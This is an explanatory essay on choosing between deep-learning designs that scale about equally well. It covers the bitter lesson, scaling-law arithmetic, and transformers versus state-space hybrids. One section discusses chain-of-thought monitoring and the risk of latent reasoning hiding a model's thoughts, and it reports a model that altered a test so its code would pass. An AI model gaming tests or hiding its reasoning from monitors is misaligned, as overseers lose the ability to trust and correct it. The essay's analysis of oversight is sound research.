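# Choosing between deep learning approaches that scale about equally well

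## The bitter lesson and the room it leaves for choice

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train large networks of simple numerical units on data, instead of programming the behaviour they want. Suppose a developer has two deep learning designs for the same product that perform almost equally well for the same money. One writes out its reasoning in English that a reviewer can check, while the other reasons in long lists of numbers that nobody can yet read. Can the developer pick the design that is easier to oversee?

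In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton used the term "the bitter lesson" for his observation that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. This suggests that developers who choose a design for its safety will eventually fall behind if it makes poorer use of computation. But the observation is a much weaker guide to choosing between two methods that both make good use of growing computation, and developers now face several such choices.

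OpenAI faced a choice of this kind with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the news site The Information reported that Astra can repeat its internal processing several times before it produces each piece of text. The repeated processing leaves no written record.

### How a language model works

Astra is a language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. Such a model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output, and training adjusts them. The parameters are arranged in layers, which run one after another. According to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the largest current models probably have around 100 layers. One pass through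 all the layers, called a forward pass, predicts the next token.

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human-written text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

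All of this uses compute, meaning the arithmetic that computers carry out and, loosely, the machine time it takes. Training compute goes into setting the parameters, and inference compute goes into running the finished model for its users. A design can need little compute to train and a lot to run, or the reverse, so "equally efficient" is ambiguous unless we specify training or inference. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, an essay by a podcaster who had interviewed Sutton, points out that most of the compute for language models goes to deployment.

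In a single forward pass, a network can do only as many sequential steps as it has layers. For harder problems, developers since about 2024 have trained models to write intermediate steps as text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes this text back in as input, so the text serves as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the standard kind of network, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through that text at some point.

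Developers adopted chain-of-thought reasoning because it made models more capable, and its value for oversight was a by-product. A second, automated system can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that wrote that it would "fudge" a test in a programming task, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. Even at its best, the chain of thought is an incomplete record, since a model may do some of the relevant reasoning inside the network and write down only the harmless part.

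### Sutton's argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the short essay that started the discussion, describes a pattern that recurs across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what people already know about a problem into a system, which helps for a while before the gains level off. Eventually a rival method overtakes it by relying on search (trying out very many possibilities) or on learning (adjusting itself from data or experience). Sutton's explanation is that the price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so massively more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if their computing budget were fixed, and on a fixed budget, building in existing knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.

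Speech recognition is one of Sutton's cases. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed far more computation and much less linguistics, and the statistical entrants won. Deep learning later replaced these models, using still more computation, very large training sets and even less built-in knowledge. Sutton gives similar accounts of chess, Go and computer vision.

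If his history is right, the methods that lose are those that stop improving when computers get bigger. A hand-written account of the vocal tract, for example, gains little from a machine a thousand times faster. This is uncomfortable for anyone concerned with safety, because people have some hope of understanding a system they have designed piece by piece. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay from 2023, argues that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably remain one that reveals little about how those systems work.

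### What the essay leaves open

Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but each is a very large family of methods. Every design compared below is a form of learning, and the essay contains no rule for choosing among forms of learning.

In speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat hand-built systems and then lost to neural networks, although both successful methods relied on computation and data. This may suggest that whichever method uses more computation and less human design will win. That may well hold when the difference is large, but it doesn't help in choosing between two methods that benefit about equally from more computation and contain similar amounts of human design. Some human design also survives in the methods that win. By Sutton's own account, modern vision networks still have convolution built in (an operation that applies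 the same small filter across a whole image), along with certain kinds of invariance.

People who accept the bitter lesson can still back different methods. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported from a lecture by Sutton that he considers large-scale pretraining and language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. He puts his hopes in agents that keep learning from experience while they are in use. The companies that build language models also accept the bitter lesson and have spent accordingly, so their disagreement with Sutton must come from something other than the principle.

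*Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* puts the lesson more precisely, as finding techniques that "most effectively and scalably leverage compute". A method is scalable if more compute keeps improving it, and effective if it gets a lot out of each unit of compute. The methods that lost in Sutton's historical examples weren't scalable, so no amount of money would have saved them. Two methods that both scale can still differ in effectiveness, perhaps by five per cent or perhaps tenfold, but a developer can at least in principle make up the difference by paying for more compute.

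A program learning Go can generate new games for itself using only computation. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, objects that language offers nothing comparable, because facts and linguistic patterns have to keep coming from people. On this view, a system must depend on human knowledge when that knowledge is a large part of what it models. Human text matters for oversight too. Korbak and colleagues credit the readability of chains of thought to pretraining on human text, which gives models a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. Human input here makes the system both more capable and easier to read, whereas in Sutton's examples it held the system back.

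### Four choices within one system

Four pairs of options are live enough to test the question.

- **The network.** A transformer lets each token draw directly on every earlier token, through an operation called attention, while a state-space model carries forward a summary of the past that stays the same size however long the text becomes.
- **The generation method.** An autoregressive model produces text one token after another, while a diffusion language model starts from masked or random tokens and refines many positions at once over several passes.
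- **The training signal.** In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the individual steps that led there.
- **The form of reasoning.** A model can reason at length in a written chain of thought or in its internal numbers, which is called latent reasoning or "neuralese".

These four choices concern different levels of a system, and a developer makes all of them when building one. The usual combination today is a transformer that generates text autoregressively, learns to reason mainly from outcome rewards and writes its reasoning down. A developer could change one of these and keep the other three. Some systems also mix approaches. For example, some networks combine attention layers with state-space layers. Astra's repeated processing, known as recurrent depth, is also a mixture because the model does more computation inside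 the network and still writes a chain of thought.

The levels affect one another, however. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) examined two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise the second. A developer might therefore choose the most readable option at one level and lose much of the benefit at another. The team also expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent, which would limit what any design choice can achieve.

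### The argument for letting safety break the tie

Step by step, the case for choosing the safer design goes like this:

1. For some design choices, both options keep improving as compute grows, and neither pulls far ahead.
2. The options differ in how well people can oversee the resulting system, and developers can tell which is better before they commit to one.
3. The option that is easier to oversee costs only a little more.
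4. Better oversight is worth more than that small cost.
5. Developers can therefore let safety decide.

Two approaches are comparably scalable only if measurements show that their performance stays similar over the whole range of compute that matters, since approaches that perform equally well at one scale can differ at the next.

The claim about oversight is strongest for the choice between written and latent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that models able to reason at length in internal numbers might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has defined a measure of the longest run of computation that a system can perform without passing through readable text. Developers can calculate it from the design and training recipe before training starts, so they can predict part of the difference. It is less clear which way of rewarding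 a model is safer. Korbak and colleagues think that rewarding individual steps could lead a model to reason in safer ways, but could also make the written reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. Either option might therefore be safer, depending on which effect is larger.

The monitorability tax is the additional compute or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning readable. The argument depends on how large this tax is. On an imaginary training run costing $1 billion, a readable design that needed 5% more compute would add $50 million. One that needed three times the compute would add $2 billion, and the two designs would no longer be roughly tied. The tax can also change while the designs stay the same. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* observes that latent-reasoning designs are at a heavy disadvantage when most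 training compute goes into pretraining, and at less of one in the later phases. Until recently, laboratories used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. xAI's announcement of its Grok 4 model seemed to imply that the two were about equal. Evidence that written reasoning was more efficient a few years ago may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the tax today.

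People inside the industry have said that oversight is worth making sacrifices for. The paper by Korbak and colleagues, with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asks developers to consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, including whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that development choices could easily destroy this form of oversight. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as promising at Astra's launch to "withhold scaling" if the company's ability to monitor its models fell too far. These are statements of intent, and a company gives up little by making them until a rival gains something by ignoring them.

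The argument probably works better as a reason to keep a design than as a reason to adopt one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that leading laboratories will not risk new paradigms while scaling language models still produces results. If so, laboratories will stay with what they already use, out of habit and because they have invested in it. That favours written reasoning, which is both established and more readable. A safer new design would face the same inertia, and scaling only as well as the existing one would hardly be enough to replace it.

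### The reply from competition

Sceptics can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion, because the argument ignores competition between developers. Delaney and colleagues note that a move away from human-language reasoning might deliver comparable performance at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models readable, but each has reason to fear that a rival will not. A developer that keeps its models readable bears all of the extra cost, while the benefit of safer AI goes largely to other people. Even a small saving could then be enough to make developers switch, if with every new generation it let a competitor offer lower prices or train a slightly larger model.

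Both sides can cite Astra. Pachocki said that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", and that the longest chain of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI thus appears to be limiting a technique to keep its models readable. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* raises the worry that the number of repetitions may be easy to increase, and that OpenAI or a competitor could do so as soon as there was market demand.

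The two arguments differ on how large a gap developers can safely ignore, and for how long. We can test both against the evidence on each of the four pairs, but first we need to establish what it takes to show that two approaches scale equally well.

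## How to tell whether two approaches scale equally well

To compare two approaches, researchers use each one to train a series of models of increasing size, plot the results against the compute used, and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the points. Hardly anyone can compare the approaches directly at the largest sizes, which matter most, because developers are still deciding whether to pay for those runs. Researchers extrapolate from smaller runs instead, but a difference too small to notice in those runs can be expensive at full size.

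### The scaling formula

Most scaling laws track loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. (Perplexity, another common measure, is the same quantity on a different scale.) The usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

- C is the training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.
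- L(C) is the lowest loss the approach can reach with that much compute.
- E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss would remain even with unlimited compute.
- A is a constant that sets how high the curve lies.
- α is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above E. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, it forms a straight line with steepness α.

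The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute budget well. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer can use the same budget to train a larger model or to train on more text. A poor split makes any approach look worse than it is. Developers who followed influential advice from 2020 put too much of the budget into parameters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that correcting this was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets.

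### From a gap in loss to a gap in compute

Suppose that two approaches share the same E and α, but approach 1 has the larger A. They reach the same loss when

A1·C1^(−α) = A2·C2^(−α)

Rearranging gives the compute multiplier, the number of times more compute that approach 1 needs:

k = C1/C2 = (A1/A2)^(1/α)

With α = 0.05, the exponent 1/α is 20. If approach 1 has 1% more reducible loss at a given budget, it needs about 22% more compute to catch up (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a rougher calculation, equating a 2% change in loss with a 40% change in compute.

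An exponent of 0.05 is at the low end of published estimates, partly because it comes from a version of the formula without E. Gundlach and colleagues subtract an E of 1.9 and get 0.093 for a modern transformer, and they cite another estimate as high as 0.154. Closing a 1% gap in reducible loss takes about 11% more compute at 0.093 and about 7% more at 0.154. We therefore need to know the exponent to estimate how much compute a gap in loss represents.

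Because C does not appear in the formula for k, an approach that needs 22% more compute for a small model also needs 22% more for a huge one. This changes if the exponents differ. Suppose that two approaches tie at some budget C0, but one has an exponent of 0.050 and the other 0.052. The multiplier then depends on how far the better approach has scaled:

k(C) = (C/C0)^(0.052/0.050 − 1) = (C/C0)^0.04

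| Compute, relative to the tie | Gap in reducible loss | Extra compute the worse approach needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 1.4% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.8% | 74% |

A developer can plan for a constant gap, but a growing gap puts each new generation of models at a larger disadvantage than the last. However, a developer who stops an experiment at ten times C0 would have to detect a difference of half a percent to notice the growing gap at all.

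### Gaps that grow and gaps that stay the same

A growing gap probably explains much of the transformer's success. Before transformers appeared in 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at small sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring its reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers.

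That last number is sensitive to the gap between the exponents. When they changed this gap by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to their measured values at 10^16 FLOPs, their estimate of the total gain from better algorithms ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, around a central estimate of 3,360. They also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might bring LSTMs closer to transformers. A growing advantage for the transformer seems well supported, but its size at today's budgets is uncertain.

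Most of the later refinements they tested looked like constant gains. When they removed four of them from a modern transformer, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, which they treat as hardly any difference. But by the formula above, even that difference would widen the gap by about 36% for every thousandfold increase in compute. Whether two exponents are close enough to treat as equal depends on how far the developer intends to scale.

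The gains also didn't multiply. Together, the refinements and the move to transformers made training 7.9 times more efficient at small scale, but the product of their separate gains was 21.7. So a developer who chose the more readable option at several levels of a system couldn't calculate the total loss of efficiency by multiplying the losses from each choice.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested whether architecture changes affect only the constant, as many researchers have assumed. They compared several transformer variants on budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. Making the network deeper gave a steady advantage of about 1.08 times. Adding layers partway through training, and changing how information passes between blocks of layers, gave an advantage that rose from 1.30 to 1.55 times. This 19% rise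 over a hundredfold range of compute is almost exactly the rate in the worked example.

They then trained one larger model of this growing kind, using eight times the compute of the largest run behind their fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25 FLOPs, which they give as the budget of a modern pretraining run. That budget is about 8,000 times the compute of their largest run, and they extrapolate the standard transformer's performance from even smaller runs.

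When the gap between two approaches changes with scale, their ranking can change too. In an early study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models across ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The best architecture varied with the budget. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, did well against the standard transformer at the smallest sizes but lost its lead at larger ones. Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, and its perplexity improved by only 2.7% between two sizes, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer between the same sizes. The standard transformer had the best slope of the ten, though it was not the best at every budget. However, the team pretrained every architecture with the same optimizer and number of steps, so some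 of the weaker slopes may reflect a training recipe that suited the transformer better.

### Unequal tuning and small tests

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. An approach with badly chosen hyperparameters looks worse than it is, and researchers often tune their own method more than the one they compare it with.

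Research on optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, shows how much this matters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and several newer ones were claimed to be twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting the learning rate alone could make a widely used AdamW baseline twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to 1.1 times.

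Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage shrinks as models grow. In their experiments, three of the newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times faster from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and another setting were adjusted correctly for model size. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. If they are right, the advantage only seemed to shrink because tuning was worse at larger sizes.

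Poor tuning can also hide a growing gap. When Chen and colleagues trained a modified transformer with the standard transformer's settings, its loss at a small size rose by 0.0078, and its real advantage in the exponent no longer showed. A modest tuning error can therefore be as large as the effect an experiment is meant to find, since the half-percent gap in the worked example is about 0.007 if the reducible loss is 1.5.

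Testing approaches on small models takes little compute, but small models are also the hardest to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

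Even a well-tuned set of small models gives limited information about very large ones. As compute grows, the reducible loss shrinks, so comparing two extrapolated curves increasingly means comparing two estimates of E, and small runs provide little information about E. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared pre-norm and post-norm, two transformer designs that differ in where they put normalization, an operation that rescales the numbers passing between layers. If each design had its own E, post-norm eventually performed better, at sizes beyond those they had tested, but if both shared one E, pre-norm remained better. They preferred pre-norm, which is now the usual choice, partly because it scaled better over the range they had measured and partly because post-norm was harder to tune throughout.

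Finding no difference in a small experiment is also weak evidence that none exists. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports that differences between carefully tuned architectures almost disappeared at a scale common in academic research, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The differences became measurable in 64 runs that used models of up to 8 billion parameters and ten to twenty times as many tokens. Each of the largest runs cost roughly $100,000, which helps explain why such comparisons are scarce.

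### Equal loss and unequal ability

Users care about what a model can do, and loss is only a proxy for that, but there is some evidence that it is a good one. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 6,000 model checkpoints. Models with the same training data and training loss also had closely matched loss on the correct answers to test questions, even when comparing transformers with Mamba, a state-space model.

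Those tests mostly covered general knowledge and common sense, and they can miss specific weaknesses. Allen-Zhu trained several relatives of the state-space model, including a later version of Mamba, that matched or beat transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks but could not reliably retrieve a person's birth year from a 500-token passage. Similarly, Tay and colleagues' smallest transformer and a small convolutional network had almost the same log perplexity, 2.47 and 2.50. After further training on language tasks, the transformer scored 73.6 on a reading-comprehension test and the convolutional network scored 49.5. In both cases, the weaker design struggled to find information in the text it was given.

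Loss after pretraining can also be a poor guide to what a model gains from later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differ in a single pretraining setting. It reports that a version with a loss of 2.7064 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, a later round of training on narrower data, than one with a loss of 2.6088. On the formula alone, a gap that size would suggest that much of the compute used to train the better model was wasted. Loss can also mislead when networks differ in shape. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide transformer with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers, but did slightly worse on tasks.

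Comparing task scores instead of loss does not fully solve the problem, because many tasks improve in jumps or show no clear trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that, more often than not, a task has no predictable scaling law, and Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A sound comparison therefore needs both loss, which gives a smooth curve, and task scores, which can reveal weaknesses that don't appear in the loss curve, especially if researchers pick tasks on which the design is likely to struggle.

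### Running costs and hardware speed

Halving a model's parameters and doubling its training text keeps the training compute about the same, but roughly halves the compute needed to produce each token. Developers therefore often train smaller models on more text than the scaling formula recommends.

*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) used more than 500 models to compare architectures in three ways: the best use of a fixed training budget, the performance of small models with extra training, and how performance changed with the amount of memory a model needs while it runs. Memory matters because a transformer, unlike a state-space model, stores more as the text gets longer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) also analysed inference separately when comparing transformers with a modernised LSTM.

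The same problem arises with reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but they cost substantially more to run. Anyone who looked only at the training budget would see the gain but miss the higher running cost.

Counting operations can also mislead, because some operations run more efficiently on current chips than others. In the comparison by Tay and colleagues, a small convolutional network needed only about 3% more FLOPs per pass than a small transformer but trained at little more than half the speed, completing 12.8 steps per second against the transformer's 22.7.

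Part of the speed gap between two approaches may come from software that engineers can improve. Allen-Zhu added small components to a transformer to mix information between neighbouring tokens, which increased its parameters by less than 0.2%. A simple implementation slowed training steps by 12–14%, but better code cut the slowdown to 2–3%. Engineers have already spent years making established designs fast, so a new design may look slow until somebody does the same work for it.

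### A four-part test

The formula for loss describes pretraining, but the choice of reward and much of the choice between written and latent reasoning concern what happens after pretraining. Researchers can still use the compute multiplier there by picking any measure of performance, such as the share of problems a model solves, and measuring how much more compute one approach needs to reach the same score as the other. If an approach levels off below that score, it has no multiplier, because no amount of compute would be enough.

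For each pair of options, the claim that they are comparably scalable has to meet four conditions:

1. **Same slope.** The multiplier stays roughly flat as compute grows, across several sizes and with separate tuning for each approach.
2. **Small multiplier.** The costlier approach needs only a little more compute. Careful studies of the same optimizers disagree over whether the advantage is 1.1 or 1.4 times, so a single result in that range does not establish a clear winner.
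3. **Holds on tasks.** The approaches also perform similarly on useful tasks after all their training, including tasks that are likely to expose a weakness in one of them.
4. **Holds at inference.** The gap stays small when the comparison includes the compute, memory and time needed to run the finished model on real hardware.

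## Transformers and state-space models

A state-space model's fixed-size summary lets it process long texts with much less computation than a transformer needs, but the summary cannot hold everything. Developers who use state-space layers now mostly combine them with attention, and the strongest scaling evidence comes from these hybrids.

### How attention works

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information the token needs, the key represents the kind of information it can supply, and the value is the information itself. For each new token, the layer works in three steps:

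1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, and gives each a score that is high when the two match.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values of all those tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

In symbols, with d for the length of a key, the output for token t is

y_t = Σ w_ti·v_i, where w_ti is proportional to exp(q_t·k_i / √d)

The exponential gives a very good match most of the weight, so a model can copy a phone number from fifty pages earlier, as long as the right keys match.

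The thousandth token needs 1,000 comparisons and the ten-thousandth needs 10,000, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 in total. The model also keeps all the earlier keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with every token.

### How a state-space layer works

A state-space layer keeps one block of numbers, the state, and updates it at each token:

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

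y_t = C_t·h_t

Here x_t is the current token's input, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets how the new token enters it, and C_t sets what the layer reads out from the state. h_t stays the same size however long the text becomes.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that A_t in the popular Mamba-2 layer amounts to a single number between 0 and 1. If it stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would fall to 35% of its original size after ten more tokens and to less than 0.003% after a hundred. But the layer computes a new A_t from each token, so it can preserve the state through unimportant text and clear it when the subject changes.

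Many recent hybrids use Gated DeltaNet, a layer from related research on linear attention. It also has a fixed-size state, which maps keys to values. For each token, the layer looks up the value currently stored for that token's key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. This lets it correct an old entry instead of adding a second one. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention also lets different parts of the state fade at different rates.

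Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM carried a state forward too, but they put it through a nonlinear function at every step, so a computer had to finish one token before it could start the next. The updates above only multiply and add, which means that two of them combine into one update of the same form:

h_2 = (A_2·A_1)·h_0 + (A_2·B_1·x_1 + B_2·x_2)

During training, a computer can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so it processes 16,384 tokens in 14 rounds.

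### What a fixed state saves

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues) calculates how much memory one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs at about 32,000 tokens. The attention cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, so at 8,000 tokens it takes up about a quarter as much memory.

| Memory for one layer | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 128 MiB | 512 MiB |
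| Attention with keys and values shared between groups of queries | 32 MiB | 128 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB | 1.05 MiB |

The difference in speed also depends on length. Lahoti and colleagues timed models as they read a prompt and then generated text. At 512 tokens, a small Llama transformer and Mamba-3, their new state-space model, took about the same time. When the length increased 32-fold to 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3's time increased 32-fold and the transformer's increased 219-fold. The transformer was still quicker at reading the prompt, so Mamba-3's whole advantage came from generation. This favours state-space layers in reasoning models, which generate a lot of text.

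The saving in training is smaller. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by researchers mostly at Meta, found that a one-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model needed about 18% less compute than a transformer to train on the same number of tokens, in texts of about 8,000 tokens each.

### Where a fixed state fails

On ordinary benchmarks, pure state-space models now do at least as well as transformers of the same size. Lahoti and colleagues made three changes to Mamba-2:

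- **Two inputs.** Each update draws on the previous token's input as well as the current one.
- **Rotation.** The state can rotate as well as fade. The layer can then keep track of whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, by turning the state half a turn at each one. Mamba-3 solved this task completely, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.
- **More arithmetic per memory access.** When Mamba-2 generates text, it does about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, although an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295. One version of Mamba-3 uses some of this idle capacity to do up to four times as much arithmetic at a similar speed.

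Mamba-3 and a transformer were each trained at four sizes, from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters, always on 100 billion tokens. Mamba-3's loss was lower at every size, by 0.024 to 0.028. This gap is flat enough to meet the first of the four conditions, but the comparison covers only an eightfold range of model sizes and short texts.

State-space models are weak at exact recall, as in Allen-Zhu's test with birth years. Suppose a program begins with a long list of random bits and later needs one of them. Nothing in the list shows which bit will matter, so the state has to hold them all, and a long enough list will exceed the capacity of any fixed-size state.

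Lahoti and colleagues found the same weakness on real documents. Their 1.5-billion-parameter transformer scored 48.9 and 58.4 on two tests of extracting information from loosely structured text. The basic version of Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4, even though its average on the standard benchmarks was a point higher than the transformer's.

Adding a few attention layers recovers most of the lost performance, because they keep the exact keys and values of earlier tokens while the other layers summarize those tokens. When Lahoti and colleagues used one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, the scores rose to 58.5 and 65.9, higher than the transformer's. They expect developers to use layers like theirs mainly in hybrids.

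Bae and colleagues tested recall by hiding a random seven-digit number in texts of up to 14,000 tokens. Their transformer failed almost completely beyond its training length of 8,000 tokens, and Mamba-2 often failed when the number was far back in the text. The hybrids could still find the number at up to about 1.5 times the training length.

### The OLMo Hybrid experiment

The most thorough comparison of a hybrid with a matched transformer comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues started from the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, and replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers used sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on the most recent 4,096 tokens, so Olmo 3 already needed somewhat less computation than a transformer with full attention in every layer. They trained the hybrid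 on up to 6 trillion tokens and kept its size, training speed and most of its settings close to Olmo 3's.

The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3, a transformer, with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. The transformer needed about 1.5 times as much compute to match the hybrid's loss and almost twice as much to match its MMLU score.

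To find out whether this lead would last, they trained a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Gated DeltaNet model at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each with five amounts of data. They then fitted a scaling law that treats the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Fitting all five constants left the exponents too uncertain to distinguish the architectures, so a second fit fixed both exponents at 0.22. The data coefficient B was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The differences in A and E were inconclusive. If A and E are the same for both architectures, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much data as the hybrid to reach the same loss at the same model size.

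They also project that the saving grows with model size, from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This growth is much less certain than the saving. At 10^22 FLOPs they predict that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 (1.8%) lower, but the confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Their fitted law was also off by 1.7% when they checked it against a 32-billion-parameter transformer, which is nearly as large as the predicted gap.

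After a second round of training on selected data, the hybrid beat Olmo 3 in all five areas of the institute's main test suite, though it was slightly behind on two tests that the developers had held back. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the two models used different methods for handling position in long texts, and the hybrid scored 76.9 when it used Olmo 3's method.

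The hybrid did less well after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Its final version beat Olmo 3 on MMLU, 73.6 to 69.1, but scored 10.2 against Olmo 3's 20.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The gap was smaller between versions trained to reason at length, at 55.2 to 57.6. Merrill and colleagues reused a recipe made for Olmo 3 and suspect that training data chosen for the hybrid would help. Until someone tries this, the hybrid's advantage in pretraining doesn't establish an advantage in reasoning.

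When the team ran the hybrid, its scores dropped sharply unless they turned off a standard software optimisation, apparently because small numerical errors built up in the recurrent state. At 32,000 tokens, turning off the optimisation cut the hybrid's speed from 1,499 tokens per second per chip to 654, while Olmo 3 ran at 1,247. Later software changes recovered much of the lost speed.

### Why a hybrid might need less data

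Merrill and colleagues attribute the saving to expressive power, the range of problems that a design can represent. One such problem is state tracking, or following a situation through a series of changes. In the shell game, for example, the player has to keep track of a ball while someone swaps the cups around. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer cannot follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps within its fixed number of layers.

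A Gated DeltaNet layer can, provided that its update is able to swap two stored items. Take a state with two entries and the key k = (1, −1)/√2. The matrix I − k·kᵀ replaces both entries with their average, and the information about which was which is gone. The matrix I − 2k·kᵀ exchanges them:

I − 2k·kᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

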